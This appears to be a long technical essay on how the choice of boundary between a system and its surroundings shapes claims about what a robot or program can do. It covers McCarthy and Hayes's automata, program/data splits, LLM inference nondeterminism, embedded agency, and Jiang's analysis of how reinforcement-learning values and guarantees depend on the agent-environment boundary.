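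Engineers sometimes make this kind of cut in a real robot. MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* (2009) describes a cleaning robot that worked partly by itself but asked a human supervisor for help with difficult tasks, such as opening a cabinet door. The supervisor then took over through a broadband connection and selected or adjusted prepared pieces of code. If the supervisor gets the door open, the robot's body is capable of opening it, and any failure by the robot's own program is the program's fault. But if the supervisor fails, that doesn't show that the body is incapable, because the supervisor may have missed the right sequence.

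A definition that ignores the occupant is a poor measure of skill. McCarthy and Hayes require only that a successful sequence exists, so by their definition anyone who can turn the faces of a Rubik's cube can solve it. Similarly, a program that can put any characters on a screen can display a proof of any provable theorem, because some string of characters is that proof. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, begins with a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. Kikkert argues that ability requires control over the result, which a lucky success lacks, and that the act must be available in a variety of circumstances.

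McCarthy and Hayes defined "can" for a program that is still deciding what to do. Such a program has not yet computed what it will do, so they think it should count anything its outputs could achieve as something it can do. This is reasonable when the program is choosing among moves it understands, but much less helpful when it needs a password, because knowing that some string of characters would work does not tell it which one to type. McCarthy and Hayes deal with cases like this by moving the cut.

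### Joints, nerves and will

McCarthy and Hayes imagine a person as several automata, one inside another, and make the cut in different places.

The outermost cut is at the joints, so the signals a person can set freely are their limb movements. This is the right cut for asking whether a person can fit through a hole. But it also implies that they can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, because some sequence of joint movements would produce these feats.

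The cut can also be made further in, between the nerves and the muscles. The muscles are then part of the system that receives the signals, so their limits apply, and the person can no longer jump over the building. The person can still ride a unicycle, even if they have never tried, because some pattern of nerve signals would keep them upright.

The innermost cut needs what McCarthy and Hayes call an "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, where knowledge of particular facts is stored. The organ of will can only decide to telephone the President, and the rest of the brain has to supply the number. A person who does not know the President's private number therefore cannot dial it, though they could dial the same digits if someone read them out. Similarly, someone who has never learned to ride a unicycle cannot ride one at this cut, because deciding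 to ride does not supply the skill. McCarthy later conceded that nobody can define the organ of will precisely and that it presumably does not correspond to any specific part of the brain.

This last cut resembles an old philosophical theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Hume, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if they chose to but is unable to choose to. McCarthy and Hayes give a milder example, "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". Even the innermost cut implies that the speaker can go, because the organ of will could send the decision to leave. In both examples, the obstacle is inside the part whose outputs are replaced.

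McCarthy (2002) suggests in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* that people talk this way because they often discard options with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest. They then say that they could take a discarded option but "really can't". McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed that a single sentence can use two notions of "can". They also saw that someone could keep narrowing the notion until people could do only what they actually do, which would make the word useless.

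The telephone case can also be explained without an organ of will. In *I Would If I Could* (2026), two robots want to reach Bob's room in one move, but one of them does not know whether to go right or left. The paper counts them as able to get there only if they have a uniform strategy, in which each robot makes the same choice in any two situations it cannot tell apart. They have none until someone gives the unsure robot the missing information. Similarly, a caller who does not know the President's number has no uniform strategy for dialling it. This explanation is clearer than an organ of will, but it gives up the idea that ability belongs only to the place, because what a robot can tell apart may depend on what is in its memory.

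### Five cuts in the picking robot

The picking robot is easier to cut than a person because its signals pass along a chain. Suppose its elbow still has its speed limit, its motors can lift 5 kilograms, and its planning program has only one routine, which grips a bottle from above. Suppose also that a small scheduling program tells the language model when to start on the next order. The next customer wants a green bottle that is in plain view, but the order has a misprint, so the language model will misread it.

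Each row of the table gives the signals that someone sets freely, and what the robot can do from that cut.

| Signals set freely | Lift a 40 kg crate | Turn the elbow at 120 degrees a second | Roll a bottle out from behind another | Fill the misprinted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint movements | can | can | can | can |
| Voltages to the motors | cannot | can | can | can |
| Paths for the arm | cannot | cannot | can | can |
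| Instructions to the planning program | cannot | cannot | cannot | can |
| Start signals to the language model | cannot | cannot | cannot | cannot |

The joint movements in the first row are like the leap over the building, because they ignore the strength of the motors. The misprinted order is like the President's number. Some instruction would get the robot to fetch the green bottle, but no start signal will, because the scheduler depends on how the language model interprets the order.

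A technician could use the table to find out what needs changing. The robot can roll a bottle out when someone supplies the path, but not when someone supplies only the instruction. The limit is therefore in the planning program, and a stronger motor or a better language model would not help.

### Whether this makes ability arbitrary

McCarthy and Hayes conclude that nobody should look for a single best notion of "can", because people use each of these notions in some circumstances. In *Free will and determinism*, a letter to Don Perlis, McCarthy (1984) still defended the account but admitted that his paper with Hayes had not made clear enough how many different systems of automata are needed to cover the ordinary uses of the word.

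One worry is that if what a robot can do depends on where the cut is made, there is no plain answer to whether it can do something. In *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, Garrett (2026) reports a similar objection that James Van Cleve made to the philosopher David Lewis, who also thought that what people can do is relative. On Lewis's view, as Garrett states it, people can do something relative to certain facts if those facts are compatible with their doing it. Van Cleve imagined a man threatened by a crocodile. If the man can escape relative to some facts but not others, and no facts are better than any others, then there is no answer to whether he can escape.

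But the man has a reason to prefer some facts. He is deciding whether to run, so he needs the cut at his decision. A cut there takes account of how fast his legs are and whether he knows the way out. A keeper designing an escape hatch needs to know whether a body will fit through it, and can make the cut at the joints. Both get definite answers that don't depend on what they want.

Garrett has another objection to Lewis, which McCarthy and Hayes avoid. Garrett's speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Trump is President, so on Lewis's view Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact, which is absurd. McCarthy and Hayes do not judge ability relative to a single irrelevant fact. They keep everything outside the cut as it is, and the chosen signals must produce the result by passing through it.

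Under can_b, moving the cut inward never adds an ability to affect the outside world, because the inner part can only affect it through the outputs of the larger part around it. If no movement of the man's limbs would save him from the crocodile, no decision of his would either. So each column of the picking robot's table changes at most once, from "can" to "cannot". People who disagree about where to cut can still agree about the crate if they rule out the first row, which ignores the motors.

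Under can_a the order can reverse. Suppose the next bottle may be light or heavy. The planning program can send one fixed path that gets the bottle to the box either way, because the motor controller reads the joint angles and corrects the voltages. No fixed list of voltages works for both weights. So the planning program can do something that the motor controller cannot, even though it has to act through the motor controller. To compare two claims about what a robot can do, a reader needs to know both where the cut was and whether the outputs were allowed to respond to the inputs.

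All these cuts assume one way of dividing the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes accept that a different division could give different abilities, though they argue that the usual division into people and things has a preferred status. Given a division, what a robot can do depends on where the cut is made, but it isn't arbitrary. A claim about ability becomes misleading when it leaves out the cut. For example, a seller who has steered the arm by hand might truthfully say that the picking robot can roll a bottle out from behind another, but a buyer who will only send it orders should ask who was supplying the paths.

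## The line between a program and its inputs and outputs

The picking robot's arm and server are separate objects. Inside the onboard computer, however, the planning program and the order it is processing are both patterns in the same memory. Programmers call one the program and the other its data, but the computation does not determine this division.

### Cubes from powers

Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, use the example of a program that raises a number x to the power n:

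power(n, x) = 1, if n is 0

power(n, x) = power(n/2, x)², if n is even and above 0

power(n, x) = x × power(n − 1, x), if n is odd

If n is always going to be 3, most of the work can be done before anyone supplies x:

power(3, x) = x × power(2, x) = x × power(1, x)² = x × (x × power(0, x))² = x × x²

The result is a new program, cube(x) = x × x², with one input instead of two. For x = 2 it returns 8, the same as power(3, 2). It doesn't check whether n is even, because n is no longer an input. The exponent, which was input data for power, now determines which multiplications the new program contains.

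Fixing x at 2 instead gives a program that takes n and returns a power of 2. Jones and colleagues point out that this version would hardly be faster than the original, because every test in the program depends on n. Efficiency is therefore a reason to prefer one division, but both give correct programs.

The line between program and input can also move without anyone rewriting the program. Suppose a computer runs the original power program and keeps the exponent 3 in a memory cell. Someone who only types in numbers and reads off their cubes can treat the cell as part of the program. A technician who sometimes changes the cell will treat it as an input, though both people are describing the same electrical events.

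The logician Stephen Kleene proved that any program allows this conversion. Write run(p; x, y) for the result of running program p on inputs x and y. The simplest case of Kleene's s-m-n theorem says that there is a computable function s such that, for every p, x and y,

run(p; x, y) = run(s(p, x); y)

If one side never finishes, neither does the other. The full theorem fixes m inputs and leaves n free, which gives it its name. The proof is easy, because s only has to write a new program that puts x in front of its input and then runs p. For the power program, s would write "set n to 3, then run power". As Jones and colleagues note, this construction never saves time. Their book is about doing the conversion well, which is useful when one input changes less often than the others. For example, a program that traces light rays through any scene can be converted into a much faster one for a single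 scene.

### The program as an input

Data can become part of a program, and a program can also become data. An interpreter is a program that reads the text of another program and carries it out. A universal program u is an interpreter for every program in its language:

run(u; p, x) = run(p; x)

When an interpreter runs a program that cubes numbers, the program's text is an input to the interpreter, just as the number 2 is. If someone draws the system boundary around the interpreter alone, they can't predict the output 8 without knowing that text, so the text has to cross the boundary as a signal.

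The two equations can be combined. If s fixes the interpreter's first input as the text of the cubing program, the result is again a program that takes x and returns its cube. Jones and colleagues show that this is a way of compiling, or translating a program from one language into another. Each version still returns 8 when given 2, but the running time changes. They report that running a small program through a simple interpreter often takes about ten times as long as running it directly. The machine does different work in the two cases, unlike in the memory cell example, where the technician only described the same work differently.

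### Files, libraries and the network

The picking robot's planning program reads the elbow's speed limit from a configuration file. An engineer who adjusts the file every week will think of the limit as an input, while a buyer who never opens the file will think of it as part of the program. The program also uses a library, a collection of ready-made routines, to calculate distances. If it loads the library each time it starts, an update to the library can change the arm's paths even though nobody has edited the planning program. Developers who want to prevent this can copy the library into the program.

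A boundary has to be precise when a programmer wants to repeat a run exactly, for example to study a crash that happens once in a thousand runs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes RR, a tool for repeating runs in this way. RR draws a boundary around a group of running programs, records everything unpredictable that crosses it or arises inside, and then reruns the programs with the recording in place of the outside world.

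RR's boundary lies between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. The inputs are mainly the data the kernel returns when a program makes a request, such as the contents of a file or a message from the network, and the exact moments when the kernel interrupts a program. In a replay, the planning program would receive the instruction to take one blue bottle even with the server switched off. Some other tools record a whole virtual machine, which puts the operating system inside the boundary and makes its exchanges with programs internal. That also works, but O'Callahan and colleagues considered it too cumbersome for someone who cares about only one program.

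O'Callahan and colleagues could choose where to put the boundary, but then had to find out what crossed it. A few processor instructions return the time, a random number or the number of the processor core in use, and these values don't come from the kernel's replies. A program outside the recorded group can also write into memory it shares with a program inside the group. They could often solve this problem by enlarging the group to include both programs.

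RR counts a program's own executable code as input, since the computer loads it from files when the program starts. For many applications, this code is most of the input that RR has to save.

### Where the randomness is

Most programs that need random numbers calculate them by starting from a number called the seed and repeatedly applying a fixed rule. Suppose the planning program uses such a rule to choose between two bins of identical bottles. It multiplies its current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. If the new number is below 8, it chooses the left bin, and otherwise the right.

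| Seed | Next four numbers | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 11, 10, 5 | right, right, right, left |
| 7 | 6, 1, 8, 11 | left, left, right, right |

If the seed is inside the system, the current number is part of the state and each state has exactly one successor, so the program is deterministic. If the seed comes from a clock outside the boundary and the description of the interface omits it, the same order sometimes sends the arm left and sometimes right. When all sixteen possible seeds are equally likely, the first choice is left with probability one half, and the program is random. Adding the seed to the list of inputs makes the program deterministic again, and researchers can treat the random events in a whole simulated learning task the same way. Whether the program is random therefore depends on the boundary, although the arm makes the same movements under every description.

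Language models show the same effect without a seed. At a setting called temperature zero, a model always chooses the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), without any random choice. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

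The cause was the other work on the server, which handles requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and that order can change the result because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on an ordinary computer, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such small differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

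Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic if its input includes every user's requests, but nondeterministic for a single user, who does not supply the other requests and cannot see them. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewrite changed how the server works, whereas counting everyone's requests as inputs would have changed only how it is described.

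The problem persists on current servers, according to *BlockLock* (2026), but it does not appear every time. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model answered one prompt alone and in four different batches, and only the batch of eight changed the answer, starting at the 58th token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes fixing the seed, which controls how a model samples its tokens, from making the arithmetic and the server repeatable. The owner of the picking robot could fix every seed in the warehouse and still receive a different instruction for the same order because the server batched it with another customer's requests.

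### Code with no marked agent

In reinforcement learning, the agent and the environment are often both software. Here is a complete simulation of a gripper moving along a rail towards a bottle:

1. Set gap to the bottle's position minus the gripper's position.
2. If gap is above 0, set step to 1. Otherwise set step to 0.
3. Add step to the gripper's position.
4. Go back to line 1.

If the gripper starts at 0 and the bottle is at 3, the gripper moves to 1, 2 and 3 and stays there. Line 2 looks like the agent's choice and line 3 like the environment's response. Line 1 could belong to either, because the agent might observe two positions and work out the gap, or the environment might measure the gap and send the agent one number. The gripper stops at 3 in both cases.

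Tomasik (2014) notes in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that it is not always clear which parts of a program are the agent, especially when the code is a single series of instructions like this one. A programmer could put lines 1 and 2 into a module named "Agent", but the program would still compute the same numbers. Tomasik suggests that people distinguish entities by drawing boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable. That is little help here, since line 2 uses the result of line 1, line 3 uses the result of line 2, and line 1 uses the result of line 3.

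### Which way a signal goes

So far every signal has had a direction, out of one part and into another. The mathematician Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, argues that physical laws usually specify no such direction. One of the examples is a resistor, which obeys Ohm's law:

V = R × I

Here V is the voltage across the resistor, I is the current through it, and R is its resistance. If R is 100 ohms, a 5-volt battery drives 0.05 amps through the resistor, and a device that forces 0.05 amps through it produces 5 volts across it. The voltage looks like the input in the first case and the current looks like the input in the second, but the same law holds in both.

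Willems therefore describes a system by its behaviour, the set of joint values that its variables can take. For the resistor, this is the set of all pairs (V, I) with V = 100 × I, which includes (5, 0.05) but not (5, 0.2). If the variables change over time, the set contains whole histories instead of single pairs. The model rules out some histories without having to specify which variable drives which.

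The difference matters when an engineer joins two systems. Willems imagines two water tanks, each with pipes at the bottom. For either tank alone, an engineer can reasonably treat the pressures at the pipe ends as inputs and the flows as outputs. When a pipe from one tank is connected to a pipe from the other, the two pressures at the join become equal, and whatever flows out of one tank flows into the other. The connection matches an input with an input and an output with an output, so it cannot be shown in a diagram where every arrow runs from an output to an input.

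Willems also gives the example of a spring and damper that close a door. We can treat the door as the plant (the system being controlled) and the closer as its controller, with the door's angle as the measurement. Because the closer has mass, its equation then describes a controller that calculates the door's angular acceleration from the measured angle. Engineers normally avoid such controllers because they amplify small errors in the sensor readings. But the door closer has no sensor, so the concern arises only from calling the angle an input.

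Willems notes that we can still always divide the variables into inputs that are free and outputs that depend on them in a large class of systems, those with linear equations that stay the same over time. The resistor allows two such divisions, so the choice between them is conventional. Other components allow only one, such as an ideal battery, which supplies 5 volts whatever the current, so its voltage can't be a free input.

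Willems also accepts that inputs and outputs are often essential for logic devices and information processing. Engineers build these devices so that influence runs in one direction. When the onboard computer sends a target angle to the motor controller, nothing the controller does changes what the computer sent. The gripper and the bottle, by contrast, push on each other with equal force. An engineer may list one force as an output and the other as an input, but cannot set one without setting the other.

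McCarthy and Hayes's method of cutting a part's output lines and supplying other signals works cleanly only where signals have a clear direction, as they do on the line from the computer to the motor controller. At a resistor, setting the voltage also sets the current, so an experimenter must choose which to call the output before making the cut.

### What the interface leaves out

The cubing program's interface is one number in and one number out. The computer that runs it also draws current, warms the room and wears out its fan. This short description is useful because those other effects usually don't change the answer. But suppose the computer is running the original power program and a fault flips one bit of the stored exponent, so that 011 becomes 111 in binary. The exponent is now 7, and the program gives the "cube" of 2 as 128, even though none of the listed inputs has changed.

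Undeclared signals can leave a program too. O'Callahan and colleagues report that cloud companies were reluctant to let customers read the processor's event counters, partly because they can leak information from one customer's virtual machine to another's. Neither customer's program lists the counters as an output. An engineer can add such a channel to the interface after discovering it, but a physical machine affects its surroundings in more ways than any practical list will include.

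Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses the term "Cartesian boundary" for a border between agent and environment that only sensory information and motor outputs can cross. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two examples of events that violate this boundary. A psychedelic mushroom changes how the person who eats it thinks, as well as what they see. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head stops receiving observations, rather than receiving an observation of an anvil. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version as two separate computers that exchange messages. A human being, by contrast, is made of the same kind of atoms as everything nearby.

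### An agent that its environment computes

Yudkowsky's examples show what the Cartesian description omits. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, try to do without the boundary, in a mathematical definition of the best possible agent. They start from the standard arrangement, in which the probability of what happens next is a product of two factors:

π(a | h) × ρ(o | h, a)

Here h is the history so far. The agent's policy π gives the probability of action a, and the environment's rule ρ gives the probability of observation o after that action. The environment cannot alter π.

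The first change puts the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will run next, which may differ from the one proposed. An anvil can now destroy the agent, but a separate machine with unlimited speed still does the agent's computation.

Their second change removes that machine, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. The two factors become one:

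ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁)

The symbol πₜ now stands for the agent itself at step t, as a string of bits, and ρ gives the probability of each possible next string. The agent has no factor of its own. Orseau and Ring define the value of a starting program as the expected total utility it leads to, where utility is a score for each history and each step has a weight. The best agent is the starting program below a given length that has the highest value. After the first step, the environment determines how long the agent is and how much computing it gets.

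Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to one fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Other patterns drifting across the grid may destroy the heart, and the agent may drift too. Orseau and Ring say that once the agent starts to interact with its surroundings, the boundary between them may quickly blur or disappear, and πₜ can then be read as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function scores.

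This formula still has a boundary, because someone has to specify which cells the score depends on. They could choose the heart, the original square or the entire grid. But the formula no longer relies on the assumption that the boundary keeps anything out.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) similarly treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent. In this view, the environment runs the agent roughly as an interpreter runs the text of the cubing program.

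A strict separation between an agent and its environment causes theoretical problems even when nothing can damage the agent's hardware. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, considers every environment in a very broad class that includes all the computable ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI itself falls outside that class. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the first does not consider the true environment, and the usual guarantees about its performance no longer apply.

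But a model without this separation can be less useful. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that Orseau and Ring's final model seems to capture every problem of this kind, but doubts that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring concede that it may be a step backward for AI with a narrow task, because it hides the loop of actions and observations. An engineer who wants to know why a camera image led to a bad path needs to see that loop, and can usually assume that the planning program's memory is intact. The engineer needs the embedded description when deciding whether forklifts may drive past the onboard computer.

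## Which quantities in reinforcement learning change with the boundary

An engineer who separates the agent from its environment must still decide which side the steps between them belong to. The picking robot's camera produces a large image, and a short routine shrinks it before the planning program uses it. The routine could be counted as the last stage of the environment or the first stage of the agent. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that this choice changes several basic quantities in the theory of reinforcement learning, even though the machine runs the same way.

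Jiang's main case is a program that learns to play video games. The game produces a full-size image, a routine shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small image to predict how many points each move will eventually bring. The agent's input is the small image if the routine is part of the environment, and the full-size image if the routine is part of the agent. The network receives the same small images either way, so it learns the same things and makes the same moves.

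But suppose two full screens are identical except that one shows a missile one pixel wide, which disappears when the routine shrinks the screen. On the full screens, the correct prediction for standing still is low with the missile and high without it. The small screens are identical, so they have a single correct prediction in between. Including all earlier screens in the agent's input, as Jiang does, does not remove this difference if the missile never appears at the smaller size. The correct prediction for the network to learn therefore depends on the boundary.

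### Values, Bellman errors and realizability

The value function of a policy π gives the total reward to expect after a particular action:

Q^π(s, a) = the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards

The discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value function Q* is the value function of the best policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

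Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over what may happen next, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

The right-hand side can also take any other function f in place of Q*. The Bellman operator T does this:

(Tf)(s, a) = E[r + γ max f(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error of f is the size of the difference between f and Tf, often measured as a mean square. Q* has a Bellman error of zero.

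When a problem has too many states to store a value for each one, a learner searches a set F of candidate functions, such as all the functions that one neural network can compute. Realizability is the assumption that Q* is in F. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the "universally adopted assumption" of the work it reviews. Because Q* depends on the boundary, moving the boundary can change whether realizability holds for the same learner.

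### One learner, two guarantees

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and ends the task. The learner has a single candidate function, which outputs 0.5 in both. If a routine like shrinking the screen makes A and B look identical and belongs to the environment, then there is only one situation, in which the action gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

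A standard theorem guarantees how well the learned policy will do:

v(learned policy) ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

In this formula, v is the expected total reward from the start and v* is its optimal value. C measures how well the data cover the possible actions, and is 1 when only one action is possible. The term ε is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0 here. The last term, ε_approx, is the mean squared difference between Q* and the closest candidate.

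With A and B merged, Q* is 0.5. The candidate matches it exactly, so ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is

0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5

With A and B apart, Q* is 1 in A and 0 in B. The candidate misses by 0.5 each time, so ε_approx is ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.25, and the guarantee is

0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

Both guarantees are true, because each is only a lower limit on the learner's average reward, which is 0.5. The second is uninformative, since no reward in the example is below 0. Jiang grants that a learner with only one action cannot choose a wrong one, but the theorem still gives two different guarantees for the same learner and the same data. A sharper theorem would have the same problem if it lowered its guarantee whenever the candidates do not include Q*, because they leave it out under only one of the two descriptions.

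### What changes and what stays the same

Now suppose the robot has two actions, a firm grip that works only on plastic bottles and a soft grip that works only on glass ones. Half of the bottles in the bin are plastic and half are glass. The full camera image distinguishes the two materials, but the shrunken image does not. Each pick is a separate task with a reward of 1 for success.

| Quantity | Shrinking belongs to the agent | Shrinking belongs to the environment |
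|---|---|---|
| Value of a firm grip | 1 for plastic, 0 for glass | 0.5 |
| Optimal policy | firm for plastic, soft for glass | either grip |
| Optimal value v* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared Bellman error of a function that gives 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected return of always gripping firmly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These rows follow Jiang's list. The value functions of all policies, including the optimal one, depend on the boundary, as do the optimal policy itself, its value, the Bellman operators and Bellman errors. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the total rewards, without defining what a state is. The error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, regardless of the number of states.

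The optimal value changes with the boundary because "optimal" means the best that any program could do in the agent's place, and the boundary determines what reaches that place. McCarthy and Hayes similarly define what a part "can" do by its place in the system. If the full image reaches the agent, a better program could use it to tell glass from plastic, though the present one discards the difference. Depending on the boundary, a researcher could truthfully report that the firm-gripping robot achieves 50% or 100% of the optimal reward. To compare two robots, a reader therefore needs the number of successful picks.

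### Assumptions that data cannot check

Jiang regards Bellman error as perhaps the most interesting item on the list, because many algorithms aim to make it small. Sutton and Barto built careful examples showing that even infinite data is not enough to learn the Bellman error of a single function. Jiang finds this obvious once the boundary is considered. The records of the firm and soft grips are the same in both columns of the table, so nobody can tell from them whether the error is 0.25 or 0. This does not discredit the algorithms, because none of them estimates the error directly, and the error may still be well defined relative to a whole set of candidate functions that meets certain conditions.

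Realizability is just as hard to check, as Jiang proved. The proof carries over to a robot that photographs each bottle, tries to pick it up, and records the result. Its only candidate function gives 0.5 for every photograph. The bottles could come from either of two worlds:

- Every pick succeeds or fails like the toss of a fair coin, whatever the photograph shows. The candidate is then exactly right.
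- Every possible photograph has a fixed result, which someone chose at random beforehand. The candidate is then wrong by 0.5 every time.

As long as no photograph appears twice, the records from the two worlds look alike, with successes and failures in random order. If there are a billion equally likely photographs and the robot takes 1,000, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2,000. No algorithm can then tell which world it is in noticeably better than by guessing. More data does not make the assumption hold in general, because for any amount of data, a large enough set of photographs would still make a repeat unlikely.

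An experimenter can measure a Bellman error by returning a robot to exactly the same situation and having it pick again. A simulator allows this, but someone has to decide what "the same situation" includes. Jiang points out that a programmer can restore a saved copy of the computer's memory, or repeat the same actions until the same observations recur. Both are legitimate ways of resetting, but they correspond to different boundaries, so the experimenter measures the Bellman error only for the boundary that matches the reset used.

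### Putting the random numbers in the state

A saved copy of the memory may include the random-number generator, and then the repeated pick will always turn out as it did the first time. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, a method they first presented in 2000, showed that any task with random transitions has an equivalent version of this kind. They write the next state as

s′ = g(s, a, p)

where p is a random number between 0 and 1. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, g gives the first when p is at most 1/3 and the second otherwise. They then draw all the random numbers in advance and store them in the state:

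(s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …) → (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …)

Each step uses up one number, and chance enters only through the starting state.

A policy that ignores the stored random numbers earns the same average reward as before, so the best average reward within a fixed set of such policies is also unchanged. Ng and Jordan used this to search for good policies. They drew a batch of starting states with their random numbers and tested every policy on the same batch, so that no policy scored higher just because its draws were luckier. They tested the method on learning to ride a simulated bicycle, among other tasks.

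The optimal value over all policies does change, because some policies now take the random numbers as input. Suppose the robot may try one of two bins, and a pick from either fails with probability 1/3. Without that input, a policy succeeds 2/3 of the time. A policy that has it can pick a bin that will work whenever there is one, and how often that happens depends on how the programmer wrote g.

| How the simulator decides failures | Success rate of a policy that sees the numbers |
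|---|---|
| A separate number for each bin | 8/9 |
| One number, and both bins fail if it is at most 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One number, and the left bin fails if it is at most 1/3, the right if it is above 2/3 | 1 |

The three simulators give any robot that cannot see the numbers the same task. Ng and Jordan note that g can often take many forms, and they leave the choice to the user. So the optimal value at this boundary can depend on a programming detail that has no effect on any realistic agent.

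Jiang uses the construction to explain why learning algorithms for deterministic tasks don't suit every task, even though every task is deterministic under some boundary. These algorithms avoid many of the difficulties that random transitions cause, and some of them always converge where ordinary methods can fail. But when a task is deterministic only because the boundary was moved, the algorithm's target is the Q* of an agent that knows the outcome of every chance event in advance. Candidate functions that receive only camera images cannot represent that Q*, so realizability fails badly.

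### An expert that sees too much

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert, which is often another program. Jiang was concerned about experts that plan by search, trying out continuations from a saved copy of a game's memory. If the copy includes the random-number generator, the search reveals how every random event will turn out, while the learner receives only the screen image.

Jiang constructs a case in which such an expert's demonstrations are useless. In warehouse terms, suppose the arm can approach a bottle by a careful route or a quick one and must then choose a firm or a soft grip. The firm grip is right 90% of the time after the careful route, while each grip is right half the time after the quick one. A learner that cannot observe which grip will work should take the careful route and grip firmly, which succeeds 90% of the time.

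The expert reads the random number that decides which grip will work, so it always succeeds and has no reason to prefer either route. If the expert takes both routes equally often, a learner that copies its routes and always grips firmly will succeed only 70% of the time. Giving more weight to demonstrations that earned more reward, as some imitation methods do, does not help here because every demonstration earned the full reward.

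The same mismatch arises without any random-number generator. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes a grid in which a teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and walks straight to the goal. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn around to look for obstacles, which the teacher never demonstrates. The student can copy the teacher exactly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student can observe. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, some error will remain after any amount of training.

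Mammadov and colleagues deal with this by changing the teacher. Their teacher acts on a compressed description of its observations, which they train to match a description computed from the student's observations of the same moment. They don't let training for reward change these descriptions, because the teacher's private information would then leak back in. In effect, they move the teacher's boundary to match the student's. In their simulated tasks, this narrowed the gap between teacher and student and outperformed strong rival methods.

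*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that answer questions about pictures. The teacher receives the relevant part of the picture already cut out, so it never demonstrates how to find that part. Weighting the teacher's answers differently cannot add the missing demonstration.

### Guarantees without a boundary

Jiang also shows how to restate a guarantee so that it no longer depends on the boundary. A candidate function gives the same number for each recorded pick whether the shrinking belongs to the robot or to its environment, and so do averages of these numbers over data that the robot could collect by acting. The average reward in one particular state does depend on the boundary, because it depends on which picks count as being in the same state. Jiang therefore allows only the overall averages.

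In place of realizability, Jiang requires a "valid" candidate, f*, that meets two conditions:

1. Its average prediction equals the average reward, on the data that would result from following any policy the candidates could produce.
2. Every other candidate's mean squared error is larger than that of f* by exactly the mean squared difference between the two candidates.

The guarantee then becomes

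v(learned policy) ≥ v(policy of f*) − 2√(Cε)

with a version of C that refers only to the candidates. In the smallest example, the function that gives 0.5 has the right average whether A and B are merged or apart, so the guarantee is 0.5 either way.

A correct average is not enough by itself. Suppose A and B both always yield a reward of 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and another predicts 0.6 in both. The first has the right average, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second, so a learner that minimises squared error will choose the second. Condition 2 excludes the first candidate because the second has a smaller error.

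For tasks with many steps, Jiang analyses fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that improves its predictions in rounds. Each round selects the candidate that best fits the observed reward plus the previous candidate's discounted prediction for the best next action. The usual analysis assumes Bellman completeness, which means that Tf is in F for every f in F. Jiang instead requires F to contain, for every f, a valid prediction of the quantity that the next round tries to fit. Both conditions are demanding because they must hold for every candidate. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a single function to F can break Bellman completeness, and it can break Jiang's condition too.

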